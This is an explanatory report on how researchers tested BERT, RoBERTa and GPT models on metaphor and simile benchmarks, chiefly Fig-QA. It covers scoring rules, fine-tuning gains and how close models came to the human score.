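# Figurative-language benchmarks for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT models, and whether fine-tuning is needed to approach human scores

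## What does it mean to test a language model on figurative language?

Figurative language uses words to convey something other than their literal meaning. It is common in ordinary speech and writing. Shutova, in *Design and Evaluation of Metaphor Processing Systems* (2015), put the rate of metaphor alone at about one in every three sentences of general text. A language model is a program that has learned to predict words by training on a very large body of text. Between 2021 and 2022, several research groups built tests of whether these programs can work out what a metaphor, simile or idiom means.

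Liu, Cui and colleagues (2022) found in *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 scored far below people on Fig-QA, a test of metaphor interpretation. After further training on examples of the same kind, RoBERTa came within about four percentage points of the human score. The result does not establish whether models need that extra training, because the low initial scores could have come from how the researchers questioned the models, or from the models' size or age.

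### Figures of speech

A metaphor, such as "that lawyer is a shark", describes one thing as though it were another. A simile, such as "the lawyer is like a shark", makes the comparison openly with "like", "as" or a similar word. An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning does not follow from its separate words, such as "turn a blind eye", which means to ignore something deliberately. Researchers don't always keep these categories separate. Shutova counts "turned a blind eye" as a metaphor several words long, and Liu and colleagues call all the items in Fig-QA metaphors, although many are similes in form.

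In the simile "the lawyer is like a shark", the lawyer is the topic, the shark is the vehicle, and aggression is the property they share. To interpret it, a listener has to find that property and apply it to the lawyer, while ignoring other properties of sharks, such as having gills and living in the sea. Some similes name the property, and the listener then has to judge its degree. For example, one Fig-QA item describes a woman's commitment as being as sturdy as either oak or plywood. Both versions use the word "sturdy", so the listener has to know something about plywood to conclude that the second means she is not committed.

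Metaphors also differ in how familiar they are. Tong, Shutova and Lewis (2021), in *Recent advances in neural metaphor processing*, give "attack one's argument" as an example of a conventional metaphor. Dictionaries list that sense of "attack", and few native speakers would notice anything figurative in it. Their example of a novel metaphor is "Fear coiled around his heart". The dictionary they consulted has only one sense for the verb "coil", the movement of something long and thin, so the reader has to think of fear as a snake. Many metaphors fall in between, and Shutova follows the psychologist Raymond Gibbs in treating the difference as a continuum.

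The difference between familiar and new metaphors matters when designing a test. A language model's training data probably includes "a solid plan" thousands of times, in contexts that make the meaning clear, so the model can handle "solid" there as it handles any word with two senses. It has no such examples to draw on for a newly invented metaphor.

### Two kinds of model, and how researchers train them

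Every model in this report begins with pretraining, in which a computer adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts words in raw text well. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answers are words already in it. BERT and the GPT models differ in which words they learn to predict and in the context they use to predict them.

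BERT is a masked language model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the word pieces in each passage at random, replaced most of them with a blank, and trained the model to recover the originals from the text on both sides. In "the lawyer is like a ____, and nobody dares to cross him", the model can use the words after the blank as well as those before it. They also trained it to predict whether the second of two sentences had followed the first in the source or had been picked at random from elsewhere. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. RoBERTa keeps BERT's basic design. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated BERT's pretraining with different settings and amounts of data, and concluded that BERT had received far too little training. RoBERTa did better than BERT on several standard tests.

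OpenAI's GPT models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each word from only the words before it. Given "the lawyer is like a", a GPT model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Researchers can multiply the probabilities of each word in a sentence to get the probability of the whole sentence. Masked models don't give this probability directly, so researchers have to test the two kinds of model differently.

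Devlin and colleagues argued that reading text only from left to right handicaps a model on tasks about whole sentences. They built one version of BERT to the same size as the first GPT, with a nearly identical architecture. After training on each task, it averaged 79.6 across a standard collection of language tests, compared with GPT's 75.1. Later comparisons are harder to interpret because the largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about five hundred times as many as the larger BERT. A difference between their scores could come from the design or the size.

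Pretraining teaches BERT to fill in blanks, but not to answer multiple-choice questions. Devlin and colleagues therefore added a small output layer for each task and continued training all the parameters on labelled examples of that task, a process called task fine-tuning. This produces a separate copy of the model for every task, but they could reproduce any result in their paper within an hour on a single specialised processor. BERT was designed to be fine-tuned, so a finding that it needs fine-tuning partly reflects that design.

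Instruction tuning is also further training, but it teaches the model to follow requests in general rather than to do well on one benchmark. Developers train the model on many kinds of request, paired with good responses. A present-day chatbot that was never fine-tuned on a metaphor task has still had much training beyond predicting words, so "without fine-tuning" means something different for it than for the original GPT-3.

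Researchers can also test a model without training it on the task. In zero-shot testing, the model receives the question with no worked examples. In few-shot testing, the prompt (the text given to the model) includes a few solved examples before the question, but the model's parameters don't change. Transfer means fine-tuning a model on one task and testing it on another. Liu and colleagues used transfer for BERT and RoBERTa in the Fig-QA study because they could not test those models zero-shot in the way they tested GPT-3. They fine-tuned both on WinoGrande, a set of common-sense problems with two possible answers, and treated the resulting scores on metaphors as the closest equivalent to zero-shot scores. This is a reasonable substitute, though it gave BERT and RoBERTa practice in choosing between two answers, which GPT-3 did not have.

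### Detecting a metaphor and interpreting it

Shutova divides automatic metaphor processing into two tasks. Identification, or detection, means telling metaphorical language from literal language. Interpretation means working out what the metaphor means. Given "he shot down all of my arguments", a detection system should mark "shot down" as metaphorical, while an interpretation system should produce something like "he refuted them". Interpretation is useful in translation. Shutova notes that German has no equivalent phrase about shooting arguments down, so translating it word for word produces nonsense.

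Before 2021, most research was on detection, largely because of the available data. The linguist Gerard Steen and colleagues had published the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus in 2010, with roughly 200,000 words of British news, fiction, academic prose and conversation. Their annotators established each word's meaning in context, then asked whether it had a more basic meaning elsewhere, such as one that was more concrete or closer to bodily action. If the two meanings contrasted, but a reader could understand the contextual meaning by comparison with the basic one, they marked the word as metaphorical. Annotators had to interpret each word to label it, but the corpus records only their labels.

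In 2015 Shutova wrote that the field still had no common task or shared data, which made its methods hard to compare. The remedy was a shared task, a competition in which every team trains a system on the same data and the organisers score it on texts they have held back. Leong, Beigman Klebanov and Shutova (2018), in *A Report on the 2018 VUA Metaphor Detection Shared Task*, chose the Amsterdam corpus because it was large, available, reliably annotated and already popular. They scored the systems by F1, which combines the share of flagged words that are metaphors with the share of all metaphors that the system finds. Accuracy would have been misleading because metaphors make up less than a fifth of the content words, so a system that called them all literal would be right more than 80% of the time.

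The best system in 2018 reached an F1 of 0.651, where 1 is perfect. Two years later the organisers repeated the exercise and added essays by learners of English. Leong, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues (2020) reported a best score of 0.769 on the same Amsterdam data in *A Report on the 2020 VUA and TOEFL Metaphor Detection Shared Task*. More than half of the systems now used BERT or a variant of it, and the 2018 winner would have come eleventh.

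This was real progress, but a rising detection score is little evidence of better interpretation. The 2018 report opens with a list of metaphors and their literal meanings. For example, the organisers explain "Authority is a chair, it needs legs to stand" as meaning that authority is useless without support. Teams did not have to produce or recognise such explanations. A system can flag "chair" merely because it is an odd word to find beside "authority", and some detection systems worked this way. Tong and colleagues describe one that marked a pair of words as metaphorical whenever their numerical representations were sufficiently different. It scored 0.71 and 0.76 on two collections of short phrases without working out what any phrase meant.

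The corpus also contained few difficult metaphors. Do Dinh, Wieland and Gurevych (2018), in *Weeding out Conventionalized Metaphors*, had online workers compare its metaphors four at a time and pick the most novel and the most conventional in each group. They then turned these choices into a novelty score. Of 15,180 metaphorical content words, only 353, or about 2%, counted as novel. "Tight budgets" is typical of the rest. The number depends on the cutoff score, as Do Dinh and colleagues acknowledge, but no sensible cutoff would make novel metaphors common in this corpus.

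Some researchers did test interpretation, on a small scale and mostly through paraphrase. Bizzoni and Lappin (2018), in *Predicting Human Metaphor Paraphrase Judgments with Deep Neural Networks*, assembled 200 metaphorical sentences, each with four candidate paraphrases, and trained a model that judged with 75% accuracy whether a candidate was acceptable. The candidates for "My job is a dream" included "I love my job" and "I hate my job", so the model had to identify at least the speaker's attitude. Tong and colleagues doubt that paraphrase captures everything a metaphor conveys, since attacking an argument means more than criticising it. Others examined BERT directly and found, for instance, that it rates metaphors as more probable than nonsense. Liu and colleagues object that the model doesn't have to choose a meaning in such tests. By 2021, there was good evidence that models could detect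 metaphors, but very little about whether they could interpret them, for example by inferring that a lawyer described as a shark is aggressive.

### Benchmarks, chance and the human score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers and a scoring rule, so anyone can compare a new model with earlier ones. Interpretations of metaphors are hard to score this way because people can word the meaning of a metaphor in many acceptable ways. Most of the benchmarks from 2021 and 2022 avoid this problem by supplying candidate answers. For "The meteor was as bright as coal", Fig-QA offers "very bright" and "not bright at all".

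Fixed options make scoring easy, but they can leave out a plausible reading. Liu and colleagues give the example of a man who "hustles like he's a billionaire's son". The intended answer is that he does not hustle at all, but the sentence could equally mean that he exploits his father's contacts, and none of the options matches that reading.

With two options, random guessing gets half the questions right on average, so scores should be compared with this chance level of 50% rather than with zero. (With four options, the chance level would be 25%.) If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a score of 60% corresponds to knowing only 20% of the answers. A real model's answers don't split so neatly into known and guessed, but the calculation shows that a score in the fifties or low sixties is only a small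 improvement on guessing. Scores also vary by luck, and on the 1,146 questions of the Fig-QA test set, pure guessing would score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of attempts.

Researchers also give the same questions to people and report their score beside the models'. This human score is usually a better upper reference point than 100%, because some questions are ambiguous and others depend on a cultural reference that many people would miss. People scored 94.4% on Fig-QA, so a model that scores 90% is about four points below human performance.

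The human score depends on who took the test. Liu and colleagues recruited ten volunteers in their twenties, mostly graduate students, half of them non-native speakers of English, and each answered about 115 questions. A different group might have scored a few points higher or lower, which matters when a model trails by only a few points. The volunteers saw no solved examples beforehand, so their score is comparable to a model's zero-shot score, whereas a fine-tuned model has been trained on hundreds or thousands of similar questions.

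## How is an answer read out of each kind of model?

A person taking Fig-QA reads the metaphor and chooses an answer. The original GPT-3 and BERT only assign probabilities to words, so researchers need a rule for turning those probabilities into a choice. Different rules can give the same model very different scores.

### Comparing whole sentences

A GPT model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the separate tokens (words or pieces of words):

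P(w₁ … w_N) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

Liu and colleagues joined each metaphor to each of its two candidate answers and scored each combined text. Putting "that is to say" between the two parts raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. In *LMs stand their Ground*, Wicke (2023) used the same procedure on a wider set of models. In one of Wicke's examples, "She dances like a fairy" and "She dances like a turtle" are each combined with "she dances well" and "she dances poorly", which makes four texts to score.

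Every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, so long texts tend to lose to short ones. Suppose a five-token text has a probability of 0.2 at every token, and a ten-token text has 0.3 at every token. The products are 0.00032 and about 0.000006, so the short text wins even though each of its words was less expected. Length normalisation corrects this by taking the N-th root of the product, which is the same as averaging the logarithms:

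score = exp( (1/N) × log P(w₁ … w_N) )

The two texts now score 0.2 and 0.3. Liu and colleagues used normalised scores by default, although their first trials showed only marginal differences. (Their printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would give the least probable text the highest score.)

Call the two metaphors in a pair x₁ and x₂, their correct answers y₁ and y₂, and the score of a joined text P(x, y). The forward probability measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, given the metaphor:

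P(y₁ | x₁) = P(x₁, y₁) / (P(x₁, y₁) + P(x₁, y₂))

The model gets the item right if this is above 0.5. The paper prints P(x₁, y₁) twice in the denominator, which must be a misprint, because every forward probability would then be exactly 0.5. The backward probability fixes the answer and compares the two metaphors:

P(x₁ | y₁) = P(x₁, y₁) / (P(x₁, y₁) + P(x₂, y₁))

The two directions can disagree completely. The scores in this table are invented for illustration:

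| Metaphor | "She was committed" | "She was uncommitted" | Forward probability of "committed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁: Her commitment is as sturdy as oak | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.60 |
| x₂: Her commitment is as sturdy as plywood | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.57 |

In the forward direction, the model picks "committed" for both woods, which is right for oak and wrong for plywood. The model does respond to the metaphor, since its preference for "committed" is weaker with plywood, but "committed" is so much more likely in general that the model still picks it. In the backward direction, the model correctly picks oak for "committed" (0.030 against 0.028) and plywood for "uncommitted" (0.021 against 0.020). Each backward comparison scores the same answer with both woods, so the answer's general likelihood cancels out.

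The metaphor's own likelihood does not cancel, however. If "plywood" were a rarer word and both its scores were halved, backward scoring would choose "oak" both times, while the forward probabilities would stay the same. Backward scoring is therefore not a general solution, and the GPT models did worse backward than forward on Fig-QA.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied how an answer's own likelihood distorts multiple-choice tests. A model spreads its probability over every possible wording, including wordings that are not among the options. Asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, it may favour "bathtub". If the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", that rare phrase can lose to a commoner but wrong one such as "puddle". Their correction divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral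 lead-in:

corrected score = P(y | x) / P(y | neutral lead-in)

In the oak example, suppose "committed" has a probability of 0.585 and "uncommitted" 0.415 after a neutral lead-in. For oak, the corrected scores are 1.03 for "committed" and 0.96 for "uncommitted". For plywood, they are 0.98 for "committed" and 1.03 for "uncommitted", so the corrected forward choice is right on both items.

No scoring rule was best on every benchmark. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, was 33.2% with raw probabilities, 43.8% with length normalisation and 58.0% with the correction. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues, length normalisation did best at 77.2%, and the correction scored only 53.5%. A low zero-shot score may therefore partly reflect the scoring rule. Fig-QA's forward score does not correct for the answer's own likelihood.

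### Scoring items in pairs

In the oak example, the forward choice gets one of the two items right, so item accuracy is 50%. Pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which both items are right, is 0%. Any model that ignores the metaphor will produce this pattern, because it gives the same answer to both items and exactly one of them is correct. Random guessing would get both items right in 25% of pairs, so a pair accuracy well below 25% suggests that the model is giving the same answer to both items in a pair.

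Item accuracy limits how low pair accuracy can go. Suppose there are n pairs and every item has a partner. Write a for item accuracy and p for pair accuracy, both as fractions. The model gives 2n(1 − a) wrong answers. Each of the n(1 − p) pairs that are not fully correct contains at least one of them, so

n(1 − p) ≤ 2n(1 − a), and therefore p ≥ 2a − 1.

Pair accuracy also cannot exceed item accuracy. A model that gets 90% of items right must get between 80% and 90% of pairs right, while one that gets 50% of items right could get anywhere from 0% to 50% of pairs right. Some of the pair accuracies reported for Fig-QA are below the minimum implied by the item accuracies, so the two cannot come from the same answers if every item had a partner.

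### Scoring with a masked model

BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks, so the simplest way to test them is with a fill-in-the-blank question. In *Can Pre-trained Language Models Interpret Similes as Smart as Human?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2022) removed the property from similes such as "My client is as ____ as a newborn lamb" and offered four options: innocent, delicious, legal and guilty. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the option with the highest probability is its answer. This requires no additions to the model and no further training. He and colleagues also fine-tuned the models by having them fill in the missing property in 4,510 similes from books.

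The method works only when the property is a single token, so He et al. replaced longer properties with single-token synonyms. It can't be applied directly to "The lawyer is like a shark", which states no property to mask, or to Fig-QA, where the answers are usually several words long.

For longer texts, researchers can hide each token in turn. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, made one copy of the sentence for every token, with that token blanked out. The model predicts the missing token in each copy from the words on both sides. Adding up the logarithms of those probabilities gives the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL):

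PLL(W) = log P(w₁ | all the other tokens) + … + log P(w_N | all the other tokens)

Computing a masked model's pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) for a twelve-token sentence takes twelve passes through the model, whereas a GPT model can score the sentence in one. The PLL also isn't the sentence's true log probability. Salazar and colleagues showed this with the phrase "San Francisco". GPT-2 gave it a log probability of −8.693, mostly because "San" is hard to predict with nothing before it. RoBERTa's PLL was −1.006, because "San" is almost certain once "Francisco" is visible. PLL measures how well the words fit one another, so a rare phrase can score highly.

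When a model chooses between two sentences, its score only has to rank them correctly. Salazar and colleagues tested this on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatically acceptable. Without fine-tuning, the larger BERT preferred the acceptable sentence 84.8% of the time, compared with 82.6% for a GPT-2 of similar size. BLiMP tests grammar, so these results don't directly measure how models handle metaphors, but they show that masked models can make two-way choices after pretraining alone.

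PLL scores a word far too high when the model splits it into several tokens. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, give the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". Each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible. An answer such as "uncommitted" could gain the same unfair advantage. Kauf and Ivanova fix this by hiding the later pieces of a word along with the piece being predicted. This raised the smaller RoBERTa's score on BLiMP from 85.4% to 86.7%, and the scores of the other models they tested by less.

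### Training the model to choose

Masked models don't directly give the probability of a sentence, so Liu and colleagues ruled out a zero-shot test of BERT and RoBERTa and used a classifier instead. The input is one string containing a start marker, the metaphor and both answers, with separators between them. The model converts every token into a list of numbers, and an added layer uses the start marker's list to choose between the answers. This layer starts untrained, so its choices are arbitrary before fine-tuning, and even the transfer score required training on WinoGrande.

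The BERT or RoBERTa classifier receives both answers together, whereas a GPT model scores each in a separate text. BERT and RoBERTa were also trained on the right and wrong answers side by side, while the GPT models were trained only on the right ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in training makes the comparison of fine-tuned models unfair.

Liu and colleagues could have used PLL to get a zero-shot score instead of using transfer. They cite a finding, obtained with PLL, that BERT gives metaphors higher scores than nonsense. Abramson and Emami (2022), in *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring*, had also applied PLL to WinoGrande itself. Without fine-tuning, the larger RoBERTa scored 70.77% and the larger BERT 57.32%. RoBERTa took just under four hours to make 64,505 comparisons on a machine with four graphics processors. At that rate,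 the 1,146 questions in the Fig-QA test set would take about four minutes.

These results do not show what BERT and RoBERTa would have scored on metaphors with PLL. They could have done worse than under transfer, since a PLL score partly depends on how likely the answer is by itself. But GPT-3's forward score has the same weakness, so using PLL would have made the comparison between the two kinds of model fairer.

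Later work supports the view that masked models can answer without a trained classifier. In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, Samuel (2024) tested DeBERTa, an improved version of BERT, with a modified PLL that hides two extra tokens to the right of each target. With one worked example in the prompt, DeBERTa averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 68.9 for the largest GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size. Fine-tuning still raised DeBERTa's score by over 20 points.

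### Using a model trained on inference

Liu and colleagues also tried transfer from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An NLI model receives the metaphor as the first sentence and one answer as the second, and scores three labels: entailment (the second follows), contradiction and neutral. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pairing the oak sentence with "committed" gives 1.2 for entailment, 2.5 for neutral and −0.5 for contradiction, while pairing it with "uncommitted" gives 0.1, 1.9 and 0.8. The model's top label would be neutral for both answers, which is incorrect.

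To make the model choose an answer, Liu and colleagues subtracted the contradiction score from the entailment score for each answer and chose the one with the higher result. Here that is "committed", with 1.7 against −0.7. This raised RoBERTa's score on Fig-QA from 50.47% to 66.32% with no further training, although the 50.47% comes from a choice among three labels, where guessing would score about 33%.

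Other researchers have used different rules. Comșa, Eisenschlos and Narayanan (2022), in *MiQA*, a test of inference from common metaphors, scored each answer by one minus the probability of contradiction, so a neutral verdict counted in the answer's favour. They chose this rule because it worked better on MiQA than the entailment probability, which may slightly inflate the models' scores. Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, had the model judge one literal sentence at a time. RoBERTa wrongly decided that a family lying "like gray slabs of cement" did not imply a family lying unconscious. A test with two answers could have hidden this mistake if the other answer had scored even lower.

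### Asking in words

A researcher can ask a chat model directly for its answer. Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023), in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, gave GPT-4 each Fig-QA metaphor with its two answers, labelled A and B, and asked which was "a better interpretation". On 3.35% of the questions (about 38), GPT-4 replied that neither was a direct interpretation, and they counted those replies as wrong. The forward rule, by contrast, always produces a choice. GPT-4's prompt also contained both answers, while GPT-3's did not, so a comparison of their scores reflects a change in the question as well as the model.

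*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compares direct probability measurements with three ways of asking for a judgement in words. Comșa and colleagues combined the two approaches in MiQA by listing both options in the prompt and comparing the probability of each as the continuation. They tried several wordings for each model and kept the one that worked best zero-shot.

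They also asked PaLM, a large Google model, open questions and marked the replies by hand. One question was whether "I am sticking to my plans" could imply "I am using an adhesive". A correct reply earned one point and an ambiguous one half a point. Another question was whether "My future looks bright" could imply a use for sunglasses, and they marked PaLM's reply that it was "a bit of a stretch" as ambiguous. The markers' agreement was only moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

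## What did Fig-QA find before and after fine-tuning?

Among models not trained on metaphors, the largest GPT-3 did best on Fig-QA, answering 68.41% of the questions correctly. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa reached 90.32%, compared with 94.42% for people. Liu and colleagues published these results at a computational linguistics conference in July 2022 and concluded that models performed well above chance but still below people, particularly when given few or no examples.

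### How crowdworkers wrote the questions

Workers paid to do small tasks on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the questions. Liu and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate above 98%. Each worker wrote pairs of sentences that began with the same words and ended in metaphors with opposite or very different meanings, plus a literal version of each. For example, one worker wrote that life is as easy as kindergarten, either "for a high school senior" or "for a newborn", and gave the literal versions as life being basic and life being beyond comprehension. Another pair compared an atom to a solar system and to a cloud. Answering that one requires knowing that electrons orbit the nucleus in the first picture and are spread out as probabilities in the second.

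Workers were asked to write rare or creative metaphors that seldom appear online or in print but are still easy to understand. The page showed three random words with many metaphorical uses to help workers who got stuck. Workers earned 33 cents a pair, or about $20 an hour at the speed of the one author who timed the task. Ichien and colleagues doubt that all the metaphors are original, and some are close to stock phrases, such as "moved as fast as a turtle".

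Three of the authors then checked the sentences by hand, each taking about a third. They removed sentences that made no sense, such as "He was resourceful like toilet paper", and those that had severe language errors or broke the format. One worker broke the format by comparing a weak attack to a feather and to a breeze, which gave both versions the same meaning. The check removed 23% of the 13,324 sentences, leaving 10,256. It probably raised the human score, because every remaining question had already made sense to at least one reader.

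Liu and colleagues used 8,016 sentences for training, 1,094 for development (trying out settings) and 1,146 for testing. They collected the sentences in two rounds. The first produced all the test and development sentences and 1,458 of the training sentences, and the second produced the other 6,558. For the second round, they invited back workers who had written especially good examples in the first. The training set therefore probably includes sentences by some of the people who wrote the test questions, so a fine-tuned model could have scored higher by learning those writers' habits.

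The *Dataset Card for Fig-QA* states that the test answers are not public, so later researchers have often used the development set instead. For example, *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) compares newer models' scores on the development set with RoBERTa's 90.32% on the test set. Such comparisons are only approximate.

### Scores without training on metaphors

The accuracies below are test-set percentages from the paper's preprint. Each fine-tuned score is the average of five training runs. "L" and "XL" are the paper's labels for a smaller and a larger training set.

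| Model | Before fine-tuning on Fig-QA | Fine-tuned (L) | Fine-tuned (XL) | Gain with XL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.42 | – | – | – |
| RoBERTa | 66.18 (transfer) | 89.22 | 90.32 | 24.14 |
| BERT | 58.14 (transfer) | 83.16 | 85.69 | 27.55 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 68.41 | not tested | not tested | – |
| GPT-3 Curie | 65.35 | 79.04 | 81.94 | 16.59 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 62.91 | 73.97 | 77.31 | 14.40 |
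| GPT-3 Ada | 59.08 | 69.17 | 73.56 | 14.48 |
| GPT-neo | 56.89 | 69.98 | 72.00 | 15.11 |
| GPT-2 | 53.93 | 54.80 | 62.65 | 8.72 |

Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci are four sizes of GPT-3, from smallest to largest. Davinci has 500 times as many parameters as Ada and scored nine points higher, at 68.41% compared with 59.08%. After correcting for guessing, Davinci's score is about 37%, Ada's is about 18%, and the human score is about 89%.

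For BERT and RoBERTa, the first column shows transfer scores from WinoGrande, which Liu and colleagues call "zero-shot" in quotation marks. RoBERTa scored 66.18% after training on WinoGrande and 66.32% after training on four collections of natural language inference problems, a difference of at most two questions. Since two quite different training tasks gave almost the same result, the choice of WinoGrande probably had little effect on RoBERTa's starting score.

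Wicke repeated the zero-shot test of the GPT models on 1,438 sentences from the training and development sets. Each sentence contained a verb that people had rated for how much its meaning involves the human body. The largest GPT-3 scored 66.7% and the smallest 59.4%, close to the original results. Two large models from other developers scored between these, OPT (13 billion parameters) at 62.7% and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) at 64.8%. Low zero-shot scores were therefore not limited to GPT-3 or to the 1,146 test questions. But Wicke used the same scoring procedure, so these results cannot show whether that procedure underrates the models.

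It is also uncertain which model produced the 68.41%. Liu and colleagues describe it only as GPT-3 Davinci, with 175 billion parameters. Kabra, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding*, called it text-davinci-002, a later version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Two people worked on both papers, which makes the later description more credible. If it is right, the best "zero-shot" score came from a model that had already had some instruction tuning. Kabra and colleagues tested the next version, text-davinci-003, which scored 74.86% on the development set.

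### What fine-tuning added

Liu and colleagues improved every model they fine-tuned. With the larger training set, the three GPT-3 models gained between 14 and 17 points, RoBERTa gained 24 and BERT nearly 28. RoBERTa got about 111 of the 1,146 questions wrong, down from about 388, and closed 85% of its initial gap to the human score. GPT-2, the smallest model at 117 million parameters, gained less than one point from the smaller training set and almost nine from the larger one.

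Size does not explain why BERT and RoBERTa did best. Both have about 350 million parameters, the same as Ada, which scored only 73.56%. They also beat Curie, a larger GPT-3 model.

A more likely explanation is that only BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on the wrong answers as well as the right ones, which trained them to make the choice the test requires. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be one reason for these two models' higher scores, since the GPT models tended to pick whichever answer was more probable by itself. They propose putting both answers into the prompt when fine-tuning a GPT model, but left that for later work. RoBERTa's eight-point lead over Curie is therefore weak evidence that masked models are better at interpreting metaphors.

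The comparison also leaves out Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, which Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune because of the cost. Their whole computing budget was about $100. If Davinci had gained as much from fine-tuning as the smaller GPT-3 models did, it would have scored between 83% and 85%, still below RoBERTa. This is only an extrapolation, and it assumes that Davinci would also have been trained on correct answers alone.

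It is harder to tell how many examples RoBERTa needed, because the paper names its training sets inconsistently. One table lists a small set of 200 sentences, a medium set of 1,458 and a large set of 8,016, but the results table has columns for "L" and "XL". According to the description of the method, BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the medium set, but according to the discussion of the results, every model was trained on the small one.

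The *Dataset Card for Fig-QA* calls the three sizes S, M and XL, so "XL" is probably the full 8,016 sentences. Ichien and colleagues also read the 90.32% as the result of training on 8,016 metaphors. If so, "L" is most likely the medium set. RoBERTa would have reached 89.22% with 1,458 sentences, and the other 6,558 would have added only 1.1 points, or about 13 questions. If "L" instead means the small set, 200 sentences were enough to reach 89%. A model is unlikely to learn to interpret metaphors from scratch with so few examples, so the training would mainly have taught it to apply what it already knew to this kind of question.

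A model can learn little about individual metaphors from even the medium set, because its 1,458 sentences contain 1,198 different vehicles and most appear only once or twice. RoBERTa probably learned much of what it needed about oak, coal or kindergarten during pretraining.

Scores after fine-tuning also depend on the choice of pretrained model. Kabra and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual models on English examples and tested them on Fig-QA's development set. XLM-R, a relative of RoBERTa trained on many languages, averaged 81.50% in its larger version and 75.26% in its smaller one. A small multilingual BERT averaged 70.88%. All three remained well below the human score. The larger XLM-R's results had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across training runs, so the score from a single run could be misleading.

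### How precise is the human score?

The ten volunteers who took the test for Liu and colleagues got 64 of the 1,146 questions wrong between them.

For an accuracy p on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The margin of error is about ±1.3 percentage points for p = 0.9442 and n = 1,146, and about ±1.7 points for RoBERTa. If the two sets of errors are independent, the margin for the difference is the square root of 1.3² + 1.7², or about 2.2 points. The 4.1-point gap could then be between about 2 and 6 points.

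This calculation treats every human answer as independent, but the answers came from only ten people, so one careless volunteer would affect about 115 of them. If, for illustration, people's accuracy on such questions has a standard deviation of three points, averaging over ten people adds 3²/10 = 0.9 to the squared standard error, which was previously about 0.46. The margin for the human score rises to about ±2.3 points, and the gap to RoBERTa could be between about 1 and 7. RoBERTa was therefore probably worse than people of this kind, but the size of the difference is quite uncertain. The untuned GPT-3 scored 26 points below the volunteers, so sampling error makes little difference to that comparison.

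The volunteers also marked questions they were unsure about, such as those with unfamiliar words or cultural references. Without those questions, their score rises to 95.39%. This is a poor standard for RoBERTa's 90.32%, which includes those questions. RoBERTa might also have scored higher without them.

### Changing the prompt and the direction

Besides fine-tuning the GPT models, Liu and colleagues tried adding the phrase "that is to say", which they hoped would signal a figurative statement. This raised scores by only one or two points, far less than the 26-point gap between Davinci and people. Wicke later found that the phrase helped in every condition tested.

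Liu and colleagues also tried few-shot prompts, which placed several randomly chosen metaphors and their correct interpretations before the question. These examples generally did not help, whereas fine-tuning the GPT-3 models on the same kind of material raised their scores by more than ten points. However, the few-shot trials kept the forward scoring rule, which favours answers that are probable by themselves, and examples in a prompt may do little to correct that.

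Fine-tuning also raised the lower backward scores of some GPT models. After fine-tuning on the "L" set, Curie's backward score rose from 58.46% to 74.83%, and its forward score rose from 65.35% to 79.04%. GPT-neo also improved in both directions, while GPT-2 stayed at about 52% backward.

Liu and colleagues conclude that choosing a metaphor for a literal phrase (the backward task) is harder for language models than the reverse. The scoring rule could also produce this difference, because the metaphor's likelihood does not cancel out in backward scoring. If the two metaphors in a pair differ more in overall probability than the two answers do, a model will do worse on the backward task even if it links metaphors and meanings equally well in both directions.

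### Asking GPT-3 for its own interpretation

Multiple-choice scores don't show whether a model can explain a metaphor without being given options. So Liu and colleagues gave Davinci a tenth of the test metaphors, each followed by "That is to say", and had it continue each one four times. They read only the first sentence of each continuation because later sentences often contradicted it. In one case, the model wrote that a man was talented and then that he was not very talented.

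Three of the authors marked each continuation as correct, incorrect or literal, where "literal" meant that the model had merely restated the metaphor. They accepted any sensible reading, even if it differed from the crowdworker's, and excluded metaphors that were ambiguous without context. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.56, so they used the majority label.

By this standard, 50.8% of the continuations were correct. Excluding literal restatements, 63.9% were correct, which implies that about a fifth of the continuations were restatements. For example, Davinci continued "The sadness of her death was a flea" with "It was a flea that was a sadness". Other mistakes reversed the meaning. Davinci continued a sentence about a man with the swimming ability of a pack of dolphins with "he's got none", and described a man whose temper was a marshmallow as very easily angered. But it correctly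 interpreted a child with the energy of a sloth as lazy.
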